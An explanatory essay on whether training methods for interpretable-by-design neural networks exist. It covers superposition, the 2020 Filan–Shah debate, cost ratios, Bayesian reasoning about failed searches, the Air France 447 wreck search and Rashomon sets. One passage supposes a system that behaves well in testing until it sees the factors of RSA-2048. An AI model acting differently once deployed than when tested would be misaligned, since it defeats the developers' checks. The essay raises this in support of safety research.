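# What the lack of known interpretable-by-design training methods shows about whether any exist

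## The question, its terms and what would count as a method

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most interpretability work studies networks that have already been trained. A smaller body of work changes the training itself to produce networks whose internals people can understand, which are called *interpretable by design*. As of October 2026, no published training method is generally accepted as a way to produce networks that are both highly capable and understandable inside. Some people take this as evidence that no such method exists, and others reply that hardly anyone has looked for one.

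The two sides often mean different things by "a method" and "exists." "A method" may mean a technique that works on a toy network with a few thousand adjustable numbers, or one that works on the largest commercial language models. "Exists" is even less precise. Defining them requires some technical terms.

### Training, penalties and basins

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as pixel values or codes for pieces of text. Each unit, or *neuron*, multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. This gives the neuron's *activation*, which it passes on to later layers of neurons. The last layer produces the output. A large language model has billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand.

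Instead, engineers define a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data, and lower it by *gradient descent*. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a great many times. Writing θ for the whole list of weights and L(θ) for the loss, one step is

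θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. *The Story So Far*, an introduction for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a phrase for the result: large language models are "grown, not built".

Nothing in this loop rewards tidiness. If two settings of the weights fit the data equally well, they have the same loss, even if a person could follow one and not the other. A *regulariser* is a term or constraint that engineers add to training to break such ties. In its usual form it is a penalty:

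L_total(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ R(θ)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, R(θ) is a penalty that grows with whatever the engineers want less of, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a tangled network has a task loss of 0.28 and a penalty of 5, while a tidy one has a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 2. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.33 and 0.32, so the tidy network has the lower total. With λ at 0.005, they are 0.305 and 0.310, so the tangled network does. The tidy network is slightly worse at the task, so engineers who set λ high enough to get it give up some performance.

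A penalty has to be something a computer can calculate. There is no formula for "a person would understand this", so every regulariser for interpretability uses a stand-in, such as the number of nonzero weights. The training run cannot show whether models with a low value of the stand-in are easier to understand.

We can picture the total loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight. Gradient descent moves downhill from a random starting point. A *basin* is a region of weight settings from which training settles into similar solutions. Networks in different basins may do the same task equally well in quite different ways. A regulariser reshapes the landscape, and people pursuing interpretability by design hope that some reshaping will make training end in a basin whose solutions people can follow. This could fail because no such basin contains a capable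 network, or because one does but is so narrow that gradient descent misses it from any ordinary starting point.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

In a podcast interview by Robert Wiblin, the guest rejected the common picture of a neural network as a black box, because anyone who has the network can look at all its parameters (the weights) and activations. The difficulty is interpreting them. As the guest said, "We just don't know what any of it means."

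One reason is *superposition*, the storing of more features than a network has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a sentence is in French. Two neurons, for example, can store three features. Their activations define a point on a plane, and each feature has a direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To recover a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction and turns any negative reading into zero, a standard operation in neural networks. If one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. If two features are present at strength 1, they interfere with each other and both read 0.5. When features seldom occur together, this interference is rare, so the network can store three features in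 two neurons with little error.

Representing more features than neurons makes a network harder to interpret. Even if the first feature points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation changes with all three features, so no single label fits it. Large networks have thousands of neurons in a layer and may represent far more features than that.

The other basic unit is the *circuit*, the part of a network that carries out one identifiable task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its field as studying features, neurons, layers and connections from the bottom up to find the precise computations that turn inputs into outputs, and often the specific circuits behind a behaviour. Such work aims at *mechanistic understanding*, which means knowing the algorithm a network carries out well enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

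*Post-hoc interpretability* pursues this aim on a network already trained without regard to being understood, so the researcher has to cope with whatever superposition and entanglement ordinary training left behind. Interpretability by design intervenes before or during training, through a penalty, a constraint on the weights, a different architecture or extra labels in the training data. Someone still has to work out the finished network's circuits, often with the same tools that post-hoc researchers use. The changed training is only supposed to make that job feasible.

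### The exchange of 2020

In 2020 Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher working on how to make neural networks modular, published a post entitled "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment". (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.) Filan wanted developers to be able to use mechanistic understanding to check, before they deployed a powerful system, whether it could cause a catastrophe and might try to. He did not favour any particular design for a safe system. Ideally, he wrote, developers would regularise models for transparency during training, with little or no loss of performance. He gave two reasons for doing this during training: ordinary models might not be very transparent, and people might find it hard to design by hand a model that was both transparent and capable. He connected the second reason with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation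 that general methods that use computing power tend to beat methods in which researchers build in their own knowledge.

A commenter doubted the central step, finding it hard to believe that there would be a "simple basin" into which anyone could regularise an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as able as a person across most intellectual work). The commenter based this doubt on a quotation from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment. Dai guessed that a human-level AGI produced by deep learning for capability alone would be like "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with so many modules and interactions that no team could follow them.

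Filan replied that he thought such a basin plausible. He had some ideas about how to reach one, and he said the world had not yet thought very hard about the problem, so the lack of existing solutions was "to some extent explained away". *Explaining away* happens when learning that one explanation of a fact is true leaves less reason to believe another. If a house is silent, perhaps nobody lives there, but a visitor who learns that it is three in the morning has less reason to think so. Similarly, there may be no known method because none exists, but a lack of effort would produce the same result, and Filan took the lack of effort as given. He also cited independent evidence that interpretable solutions exist.

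The commenter then suggested, more pessimistically, that perhaps nobody had thought hard about the problem because a mechanistic understanding of a network does little to help people do useful work with it. The commenter acknowledged that this might change as AI systems became more like agents, pursuing goals over many steps.

Filan answered that the research "market" was inefficient. He believed that most people had not thought of doing this, and that those who had tried similar things had gained "semi-useful" insight. His example was the discovery that pasting a picture of a baseball onto a whale's fin makes an image classifier mistake the whale for a great white shark. He added that mechanistic transparency was probably hardest to get in recognition tasks like this one, which were what machine learning was then best at.

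The commenter applied Dai's remark more broadly than Dai stated it. Dai was describing a system whose training rewarded *only* capability, whereas Filan was proposing to add a reward for something else. Dai could therefore be right about spaghetti code even if a penalty would lead to a different network. Filan made the related point later in the thread that people only have to understand the intelligent machines they build, not all possible ones.

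The commenter's second point, about usefulness, does not undermine Filan's inference. If researchers stayed away because they saw no practical benefit, low effort still explains the lack of methods, and that lack doesn't show whether a method exists. Neglect is evidence against existence only if researchers stayed away because they judged, with some insight, that the search would fail. When Filan calls the market inefficient, he is denying that the neglect reflects much insight of this kind. The baseball example supports him only weakly, because it is a single case and comes from examining a network after ordinary training. His premise was also about 2020, so anyone who repeats the argument now needs a new estimate of the effort.

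### Three senses of "exists"

The phrase "a simple basin that we can regularise an AGI into" combines several claims, and the weaker ones can be true even if the stronger ones are false. The weakest is that at least one possible setting of a network's weights does the task well and can be understood by people. A stronger claim is that some training procedure reaches such a network from an ordinary starting point, with an attainable amount of data and computing. A still stronger claim is that people can find that procedure with a realistic budget of researchers, time and money.

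For simple tasks, the weakest claim is easy to establish. A programmer can take an algorithm she understands, such as one for sorting a short list, and set a network's weights by hand to carry it out. Gradient descent on the same task may never reach those weights. For tasks like holding a conversation, nobody can write down the algorithm, so even the weakest claim is in dispute.

The middle claim needs a restriction, because without one it follows trivially from the weakest. Suppose that a capable, understandable network exists, and call its weights θ*. Then the penalty

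R(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖²

which is the squared distance from the current weights to θ*, will draw training to that very network if λ is large enough. So a regulariser that does the job exists whenever the network does. It is also useless, since nobody can write it down without already having θ*. The middle claim is interesting only for procedures that people could specify in advance of the answer.

Researchers are looking for a quantity that a computer can calculate from any network, that people can define without knowing the solution, and whose low values go together with the network being understandable. Filan thought it clearly easier to regularise for properties with clean mathematical definitions. Rohin Shah, a critic who wrote about the post for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that a computer can more easily push such a number up or down, but saw no particular reason to expect that a more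 mathematical definition would make networks easier for people to understand.

An unsuccessful search bears most directly on the strongest of the three claims. If capable people had searched hard and found nothing, that would be good evidence that nobody can find a method with similar resources. It would be weaker evidence that no procedure produces an understandable network, and weaker still that no such network exists.

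Filan listed a separate difficulty for his own position, which is that some of the information people need to analyse an AI system might be impossible to extract from a typical neural network in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size). If true, this would limit post-hoc methods. It would not settle whether interpretability by design can work, because that approach aims to produce networks that are not typical.

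### What a method has to achieve

A method succeeds if developers can understand the networks they produce with it, the resulting explanations are faithful, and the networks remain capable. It should also be general and affordable. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own.

Filan asked only that developers, not the general public, understand a system. Shah thought even this was extremely demanding, and said that he did not understand laptops mechanistically despite long training in computer science. Filan replied that no single person needs to understand the whole system. Different people can understand different sub-systems, as long as they understand each one almost completely and know how the sub-systems combine. They can treat small faults at the lowest level as random errors that occur at a uniform rate. In that sense, he said, laptops are transparent to the companies that make them.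 Shah agreed and gave up the example, but his underlying worry remained. Engineers learned how laptops work part by part over years, whereas a network produced by a single long training run is more like a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had made one.

How deep the understanding must go depends on its purpose. Filan wanted it to cover situations that developers cannot simulate, such as a system seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a published number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two unknown primes. No training run in 2020 could contain those factors, but the world may one day produce them, and a system could in principle behave well until it sees them. No amount of testing would reveal this, but knowing the algorithm would, so the everyday sense of "interpretable" is too low a standard here. In the same thread, the commenter imagined a human chess player and a robot,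 each asked to explain a move. The human says she wanted to get more aggressive and is preparing to bring in her bishop. The robot says it examined 918,912 moves using minimax, the textbook procedure of searching through moves and countermoves for the move with the smallest worst-case loss. The commenter asked which kind of transparency would better help someone learn what mistakes each player is making. Filan thought the human's answer better reveals mistakes in chess and gives another player something to advise her on, while the robot's answer better reveals mistakes in thinking, applies across boards and points to a direct improvement, which is to search more than one move further ahead.

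He also remarked that the robot's answer is less likely to be made up after the fact. The test of *faithfulness* is meant to catch made-up explanations. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network really computes, and researchers can check it by intervention. If an explanation assigns a behaviour to one circuit, disabling that circuit should stop that behaviour and no others. Filan added that an explanation should not come from another machine learning system unless people have already made that system transparent and verified it.

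A small decision tree (a short list of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer) is understandable by any test, but it is useless for most of what people want from AI. Capability therefore has to be measured too, and the natural comparison is with an ordinary network trained for the same task with the same resources.

Generality matters because a method may work on one kind of task and fail on another. Shah expected systems other than image classifiers to be harder to understand, especially where they outperform people or work on data foreign to human senses, such as DNA or protein structures. Filan expected planning to involve crisper, more mathematical algorithms than image recognition does. Neither had evidence that settled the matter, and a method's success on one kind of task would not resolve their disagreement.

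### The cost of understanding

The *interpretability cost* of a method is the extra computing an understandable network needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an ordinary one. The human labour of reading the network has to be added to this. In 2020 Shah guessed that a group around Chris Olah at OpenAI had spent about ten person-years, over several years, on a single image classifier. At $250,000 a person-year, that is $2.5 million. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Understanding the network had therefore cost about 50,000 times as much as training it, and Shah judged that the group was only "maybe getting close" to a mechanistic understanding.

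Filan listed several corrections. Counting the researchers' time in the cost of training would lower the ratio by a factor of two at most, and counting the search for good training settings would lower it by at most another factor of two. Counting the cost of collecting data might lower it by a factor of ten. With all three corrections, the ratio would still be 1,250. Filan thought the figure overstated future costs, since Olah's group had learned a good deal about what to look for, but he agreed that even a ratio of 100 would probably be too expensive.

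Whether the ratio improves with size depends on how fast the labour of understanding a network grows compared with the compute needed to train it. Filan made a rough estimate from a paper on scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to the resources used to train it. In that paper the loss falls as C^(−0.05) when only the training compute C is limited, and as N^(−0.08) when only the number of parameters N is limited. If the two expressions can be equated, which Filan said was far from obvious, then C grows as N^1.6, and a network with ten times the parameters takes about forty times as much compute to train. If the labour of understanding grows in proportion to N, it rises only tenfold, and the ratio falls to a quarter of what it was. Shah accepted the estimate as reasonable but thought it more likely that the labour grows faster than N, because he did not expect people to find it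 easy to spot the meaningful parts of a network even where they exist. If the labour grows as N^a, the ratio improves with size when a is below 1.6 and worsens when a is above it. Even with a equal to 1, a network would have to be some 30,000 times larger for a ratio of 50,000 to fall to 100.

These figures are historical and describe post-hoc work on one ordinary network, but they show where a design method could save money. If ordinary training costs T, training with the regulariser costs T′ and the labour of understanding the result costs U, then the total cost relative to ordinary training is (T′ + U)/T. In Shah's example U makes up nearly all of the total, so a method that made training ten times more expensive would still be much cheaper overall if it cut U a thousandfold. For a system whose training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a tenfold rise in T′ could be enough to rule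 the method out.

### Three versions of the claim

Since the tests come in degrees, "a method exists" is a family of claims. Three of them cover most of what people argue about.

| Claim | Networks it covers | Cost it allows | Is there a known method in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Small networks on narrow tasks | Any | Disputed; there are partial successes |
| Intermediate | Language models good enough to be useful | Moderate: well below a hundredfold | None with general acceptance |
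| Strong | The most capable systems of the day | Little or none | None |

The strong claim is close to what Filan hoped for in 2020. He and Shah agreed that a hundredfold cost is too much, which sets a rough upper limit for the intermediate claim. In 2020 Filan could already cite a paper whose regulariser favoured networks that a small decision tree can represent, and in 2025 and 2026 other researchers reported partial successes with constrained training. A person who says "there is no known method" may therefore be right about the strong claim but wrong about the modest one.

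If a method that works on the most capable systems also counts as working on lesser ones, the strong claim implies the intermediate one, which implies the modest one. No one can then consistently consider the strong claim more probable than the modest one. Proof that no method works even on small networks would refute all three claims, but proof that none works on the largest systems would not affect the modest claim. A success on a small network would establish the modest claim. It would also rule out one way the strong claim could be false, though how much that supports the strong claim depends on whether the resources the method needs stay manageable as networks grow.

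## How to calculate what an unsuccessful search shows

An unsuccessful search for a method lowers the probability that one exists, and the size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact amount.

### The updating rule

Let p be the probability that a method exists, judged before taking the search into account. Let d, the *detection probability*, be the chance that the search made so far would have found a method if one existed. There are two ways to end up with nothing. Either a method exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or no method exists, which has probability 1 − p and makes failure certain. The probability of existence after a failed search is the first of these divided by their sum:

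P(exists | search failed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A failed search multiplies the odds that a method exists by 1 − d. Someone who starts at even odds (p = 0.5) and thinks the search had a 90% chance of finding a method if one exists (d = 0.9) ends with odds of 0.1, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 0.09.

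| Detection probability d | Result if p = 0.1 | Result if p = 0.5 | Result if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

If a search had only a 5% chance of finding an existing method, its failure hardly changes anyone's mind. Even after a thorough search fails, someone who was confident that a method exists is still near even odds, so two people can agree about d and still disagree about whether a method exists. Both d and the initial probability that a method exists depend on which version of the claim is at issue. Researchers might have had a good chance of finding a method for small networks but very little chance of finding one for the largest language models.

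The detection probability, d, is an average over all the places where a method might be. Suppose p is 0.5, with half of that in families of methods that researchers have explored and half in families that nobody has tried. If a method were in the explored families, researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding it, so d is 0.45. After the search fails, the explored families have a probability of 0.03, the untried families 0.32 and "no method" 0.65. The probability that a method exists has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35, and nearly all of what remains is in the untried families.

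### Attempts that fail together

Counting attempts as if they were independent can badly overstate d. Suppose that a method exists and that each of twenty attempts has a 5% chance of finding it. If the attempts are independent, all twenty fail with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. So d is 0.64, and a prior of 0.5 falls to 0.26.

Now suppose that all twenty attempts rely on one assumption, such as that people can follow any network with few enough nonzero weights, and that every attempt succeeds if the assumption is right. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being right, the whole set has the same 5% chance of success as each attempt, and the prior falls only to 0.49. Once one attempt has failed, the other nineteen failures add no evidence. Real research programmes are somewhere between full independence and one shared assumption. A person who gives a 25% chance to the first and a 75% chance to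 the second would use a d of about 0.20, which lowers the prior to 0.45.

Attempts can be correlated even if they share no assumptions, because they all face the same problem. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who can pay to think of a new approach or put more effort into an old one. Each approach is valid with probability ν, independently of the others. Effort on a valid approach brings success at a rate λ, which is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard, and effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. The chance that K units of effort on one approach produce nothing is therefore

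S(K) = 1 − ν + ν e^(−λK)

When an approach fails, the solver cannot tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. If a second approach then fails, the solver has more reason to think the problem is hard, and the first approach looks slightly more likely to have been valid. Wu shows that the solver's best choice is sometimes to return to an abandoned approach, which would never be the case if the solver knew how hard the problem was.

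Wu also considers a hard problem with a success rate of zero, so that nobody can ever solve it. The solver is then uncertain whether a solution exists at all, and it follows from the formula above that K units of effort on each of N approaches give

d = 1 − S(K)^N

where λ is the rate for a solvable problem. However large K becomes, d cannot exceed 1 − (1 − ν)^N. With three approaches, each with a one-in-five chance of being valid, the ceiling is 0.49, so unlimited work on those three would still leave a prior of 0.5 at 0.34. With ten approaches the ceiling rises to 0.89. More effort on the same few ideas eventually stops being informative about whether a method exists.

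### Explaining away as two causes of one fact

Filan's reply in 2020, that a lack of effort partly explains away the lack of methods, treats one fact as having two possible causes:

no method exists → **no known method** ← little effective search

Suppose a person starts with p at 0.5 and thinks it equally likely that the search was thorough, with d at 0.9, or slight, with d at 0.05. When she learns that nobody has found a method, she uses the average d of 0.475 and lowers her probability that one exists to 0.34. If she then learns that the search was slight, she raises it to 0.49, or if it was thorough, she lowers it to 0.09.

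Learning that the search was slight therefore reverses most of the earlier drop in her estimate, but it cannot raise the estimate above the 0.5 she began with. It only weakens the evidence against existence. She would need independent evidence for existence, such as Filan's, to go higher.

Sometimes confirming one cause makes another more likely, which is the opposite of explaining away (Wellman and Henrion, 1993, *Explaining 'explaining away'*). That cannot happen here if effort and existence were independent to begin with, because the nonexistence of a method by itself guarantees failure. They are not independent if researchers stayed away because they could see that the search was hopeless.

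Her information about effort must also come from something other than the failure. In the example, the failure alone raises the probability that the search was slight from 0.5 to 0.64, and the figure of 0.34 already takes this into account. If someone reasons that people cannot have looked very hard because they found nothing, and then becomes more optimistic that a method exists, they have counted the same fact twice.

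How thorough a search was depends on how much work the problem needs, not just on how many hours people worked. A thousand person-years is a thorough search if the problem needs a hundred, but not if it needs a million.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

For many research problems, nobody knows the required effort even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to handle this in his essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that each problem has a threshold D, and that people make no visible progress until they have spent D units of resources, when they solve it. He suggests calling a problem's difficulty unknown if we would not give any tenfold range of D more than about a 30% probability.

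For such problems he spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a smallest plausible value x and a largest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

so every tenfold increase in total spending is equally likely, in advance, to bring the solution.

Suppose the range covers six powers of ten, from 1 unit of effort to 1,000,000, and people have spent 100 units without success. They have covered two of the six powers, which had a one-in-three chance of containing the threshold. Cotton-Barratt's update removes the part of the range already covered and rescales the rest. Four powers remain, so if a solution lies in the range, the next tenfold increase has a 1/4 chance of finding it. That increase requires another 900 units. Doubling the total to 200 units would have only about a 7.5% chance of success.

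When people disagree about whether a solution exists, quoting only the chance of success conditional on existence is misleading, because that chance rises the longer the search fails. If p starts at 0.5, two powers of ten without success give a d of 1/3 and lower the probability of existence to 0.4. The chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds is then 0.4 × 1/4, or 10%. After five powers of ten without success, the conditional chance for the last one is 100%, but the probability that a solution exists has fallen to 0.14.

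The result also depends on the upper limit y, which is a guess. Cotton-Barratt compares his model with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and in which each further tenfold increase has the same chance of success however long the search has failed. Using a Pareto distribution still requires a guess about how thick its tail is. It also implies that the problem is certainly solvable, but Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems are impossible. A later forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid.

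Researchers usually know more about a problem than that they haven't solved it yet. For example, Cotton-Barratt points out that we can see another $100 will not solve fusion power today. Similarly, partial successes with constrained training are evidence about how far away a full method is, and we leave out this evidence if we model only success or failure.

### When absence of evidence is evidence

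Logic textbooks usually list the *argument from ignorance* (inferring that something is so because nobody has shown otherwise) as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, contrast a terrible argument of this kind, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", with one that can be good, "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already argued that the textbook cases are weak rather than invalid, and that probabilities explain why they are weak.

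The drug argument works if someone has carried out a test that would probably have revealed any side effects. Hahn and her colleagues describe a test by two numbers. Its *sensitivity* is the chance of a positive result when there is something to find, which is d. Its *selectivity* is the chance of a negative result when there is nothing to find. The updating rule above took selectivity to be 1, which means that researchers never accept a method that does not work. If selectivity is s, a failed search multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/s instead. With d at 0.3 and s at 0.8, the factor is 0.875 rather than 0.7. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence in a field where researchers often accept methods that do not work.

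The philosopher Douglas Walton gave an example where silence is very informative. If the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield, a traveller can conclude that the train does not stop there. The timetable is *epistemically closed*, meaning that it lists every stop. Hahn and colleagues point out that closure comes in degrees. Suppose the organiser of an office picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This doesn't show whether Smith is coming if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has answered, it means he is.

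A method appears in the research literature only if someone tries it, recognises that it works and publishes it. If a method exists and these steps have chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, each given the one before, then d, the chance that it appears in the literature, is 0.28. A single unlikely step therefore weakens the claim that we would have found a method if one existed. For interpretable training, recognition may be unlikely because it isn't obvious whether people can understand a given network. Publication may also be unlikely, since a company might keep a useful method to itself.

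The common reply to such arguments, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is literally true only when a search has no chance of succeeding. Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot is such a case, because it orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to see. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, examined the reply using likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. For a failed search, the ratio is 1/(1 − d), where d is the probability that the search would find a method if one exists. When d is zero, failure is equally probable whether or not a method exists. When d is 0.05, failure is 1.05 times as probable if no method exists, and when d is 0.9, it is ten times as probable. In Sober's example, finding a fossil intermediate between two living species supports the view that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one counts against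 that view, but only slightly if such fossils are rarely preserved.

A failed search is also evidence about how many solutions exist. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) study the reasoning of scientists who trust a theory partly because nobody has found a rival to it. They argue that if clever people have often tried and failed to find an alternative, we should expect fewer alternatives to exist. Their proof assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of how complex the scientific problem is. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without that assumption.

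The same reasoning applies to training methods. If exactly one method exists and the search had a 5% chance of finding it, d is 0.05. If twenty exist and the search had an independent 5% chance of finding each, d is 0.64. A failed search is therefore much stronger evidence against there being many methods than against there being one.

### The search for Air France flight 447

In all these examples d is given. In practice someone has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can send a search to the wrong place. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. French investigators knew that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. They searched in 2009 and 2010 without finding it, then asked a team of analysts to work out where it was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe their analysis in *Search for the Wreckage of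 Air France Flight AF 447*.

The team represented the possible locations by 75,000 points, each with a probability w. After each failed search they multiplied every point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

w_new(n) = (1 − d_n) w_n / Σ_m (1 − d_m) w_m

The rule for existence is the special case with two points, one of which is "nowhere" and has a d of zero. The aircraft was certainly somewhere, so a failed search could only move probability from one part of the sea floor to another. A failed search for training methods moves some of the probability to "nowhere".

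The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon meant to send out sound under water. In June and July 2009, two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. The team put the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres of a ship's track at 0.9, and refused to go higher because manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. From earlier crashes, they estimated that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they either both survived or both failed, it was 0.72. The team gave the second case three times as much weight and settled on 0.77, so they multiplied the probability of every point near the tracks by 0.23.

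The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal, and they concluded that both beacons had probably failed. The real probability of detecting this wreck had therefore been close to zero. In August 2009, the investigators had sent a sonar ship to an area that the acoustic search had not covered. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that they would not have found the wreck if they had continued to treat the first area as ruled out.

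The team's own map, based on the figure of 0.77, also lowered the probability of the area where the wreck lay. But the team had doubts about the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed, on which the wreck's position has a high probability. The investigators began the 2011 search near the centre of the 40-mile circle and found the wreck within a week.

*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) says that a joint calculation of beacon failure and wreck location would have been better than two separate maps. In the team's figures, the 0.23 chance of hearing nothing consists of a 0.16 chance that both beacons were dead and a 0.07 chance that the ships missed a working one. These figures suggest that the joint calculation would have shown about a 70% chance that both beacons had failed *if* the wreck was near the tracks. Further listening would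 then have been almost useless, like the last nineteen attempts when all of them rely on the same false assumption.

The choice of search area in 2010 added to the delay caused by the beacons. Investigators searched a rectangle, described as a 95% confidence zone, that oceanographers had calculated by tracing drifting bodies and debris back to the crash site. Stone and colleagues made a similar calculation with larger uncertainties about the currents and found a very low probability that the wreckage was in the rectangle. They blame the lack of a Bayesian plan in 2010 for a delay of up to a year. Welsh is more cautious about crediting the method, since a Bayesian analysis includes only the uncertainties that people choose to put into it.

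The team did allow for the possibility that the search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know, a kind of uncertainty that is easy to leave out. They gave this a probability of 0.7 because aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, which seemed very unlikely if the search had worked as planned. For example, if a search would have a d of 0.9 when it works, but has a 70% chance of being worthless, its overall d is 0.27, and a prior of 0.5 falls to 0.42 instead of 0.09.

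They trusted the sonar more, partly because it had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor. Interpretability researchers could run a comparable check on tasks for which a programmer has set a network's weights by hand. An understandable network exists for such a task, so researchers can count how often their training methods find one. The result would help them estimate d for the modest claim, but would help little in estimating d for large language models.

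## Reasons to expect that a method exists or does not, apart from the search

The updating rule needs a starting value p, the probability that a method exists before considering the failed search. In 2020 Filan based his optimism partly on two findings about ordinary machine learning: many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and neural networks can perform well under heavy constraints on their weights. People who doubt that a method exists point to how complicated capable networks are and how much they gain from superposition.

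### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that a data set seldom has a single best model. Usually many quite different models predict about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked what the effect implies about the existence of simple, accurate models. For a class of models F, let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on the training data, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose loss is within a margin θ of the best:

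R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best model has an error rate of 10% and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model with an error rate of up to 15%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

Their main existence theorem concerns a complex class of models that contains a simpler class. For example, the complex class might contain all linear formulas, and the simpler one only those with a few nonzero, whole-number coefficients. The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next, and that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it, so a large Rashomon set contains many simple models.

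The argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to all the good ones. Semenova and colleagues illustrate how this can fail, with the simple models bunched together in one part of the complex class and the good models somewhere else. Shah raised the same objection when Filan cited the paper. He compared the argument to inferring that some players in the NBA (the American professional basketball league) must be short because there are so many of them. Filan replied that Muggsy Bogues, at 1.60 metres tall, had played until 2001. But he conceded that the implication does not hold, and claimed only that the result suggests near-optimal interpretable models may well exist.

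If basketball teams ignored height, a large number of players would be a good reason to expect some short ones. Semenova and colleagues analyse the corresponding case for models by assuming that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one, which they admit is artificial. If the complex class is large and a share r of it is good, the probability that N simple models include at least one good model is about 1 − (1 − r)^N. With r at 1%, 459 simple models give a 99% chance. But training may select for features such as superposition that make networks harder to read, just as basketball teams select for height.

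The measured ratios are also far below 1%. Semenova and colleagues used 38 classification data sets from a public repository, most of them tables with 15 to 25 features. They could not measure the Rashomon set of their full class of models, so they sampled decision trees seven levels deep instead. Even the largest ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ percent. If simple models were scattered at random, a class would need more than 10³⁹ of them to have a good chance of containing an accurate one. The argument therefore needs a reason why simple models should be close to accurate ones.

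On these data sets, the simple models did well anyway. The researchers compared five standard algorithms, from single decision trees and logistic regression (which classifies cases by a weighted sum of their features) to large combinations of trees. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, all five performed within about five percentage points of one another on the training data, and nearly as well on new data. Semenova and colleagues suggest using this as a quick test, since a simple model is probably worth looking for if very different algorithms perform about equally well. Language fails this test because decision trees and logistic regression are far worse than large neural networks at holding a conversation. The researchers also warn that the seven-level trees they used may be a poor choice for other kinds of data, such as images.

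### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, one of the three researchers, argues that people often use black boxes where they don't need them. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, about working on New York's power grid with the electricity company Con Edison. The records were messy, and some went back to the 1880s. Her black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, she could show them to the power engineers, who helped her find faults in both the models and the data. The simple models then became much more accurate than the black boxes.

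In that project, being able to understand the model improved its performance, but the improvement depended on engineers who already knew what a sensible answer looked like.

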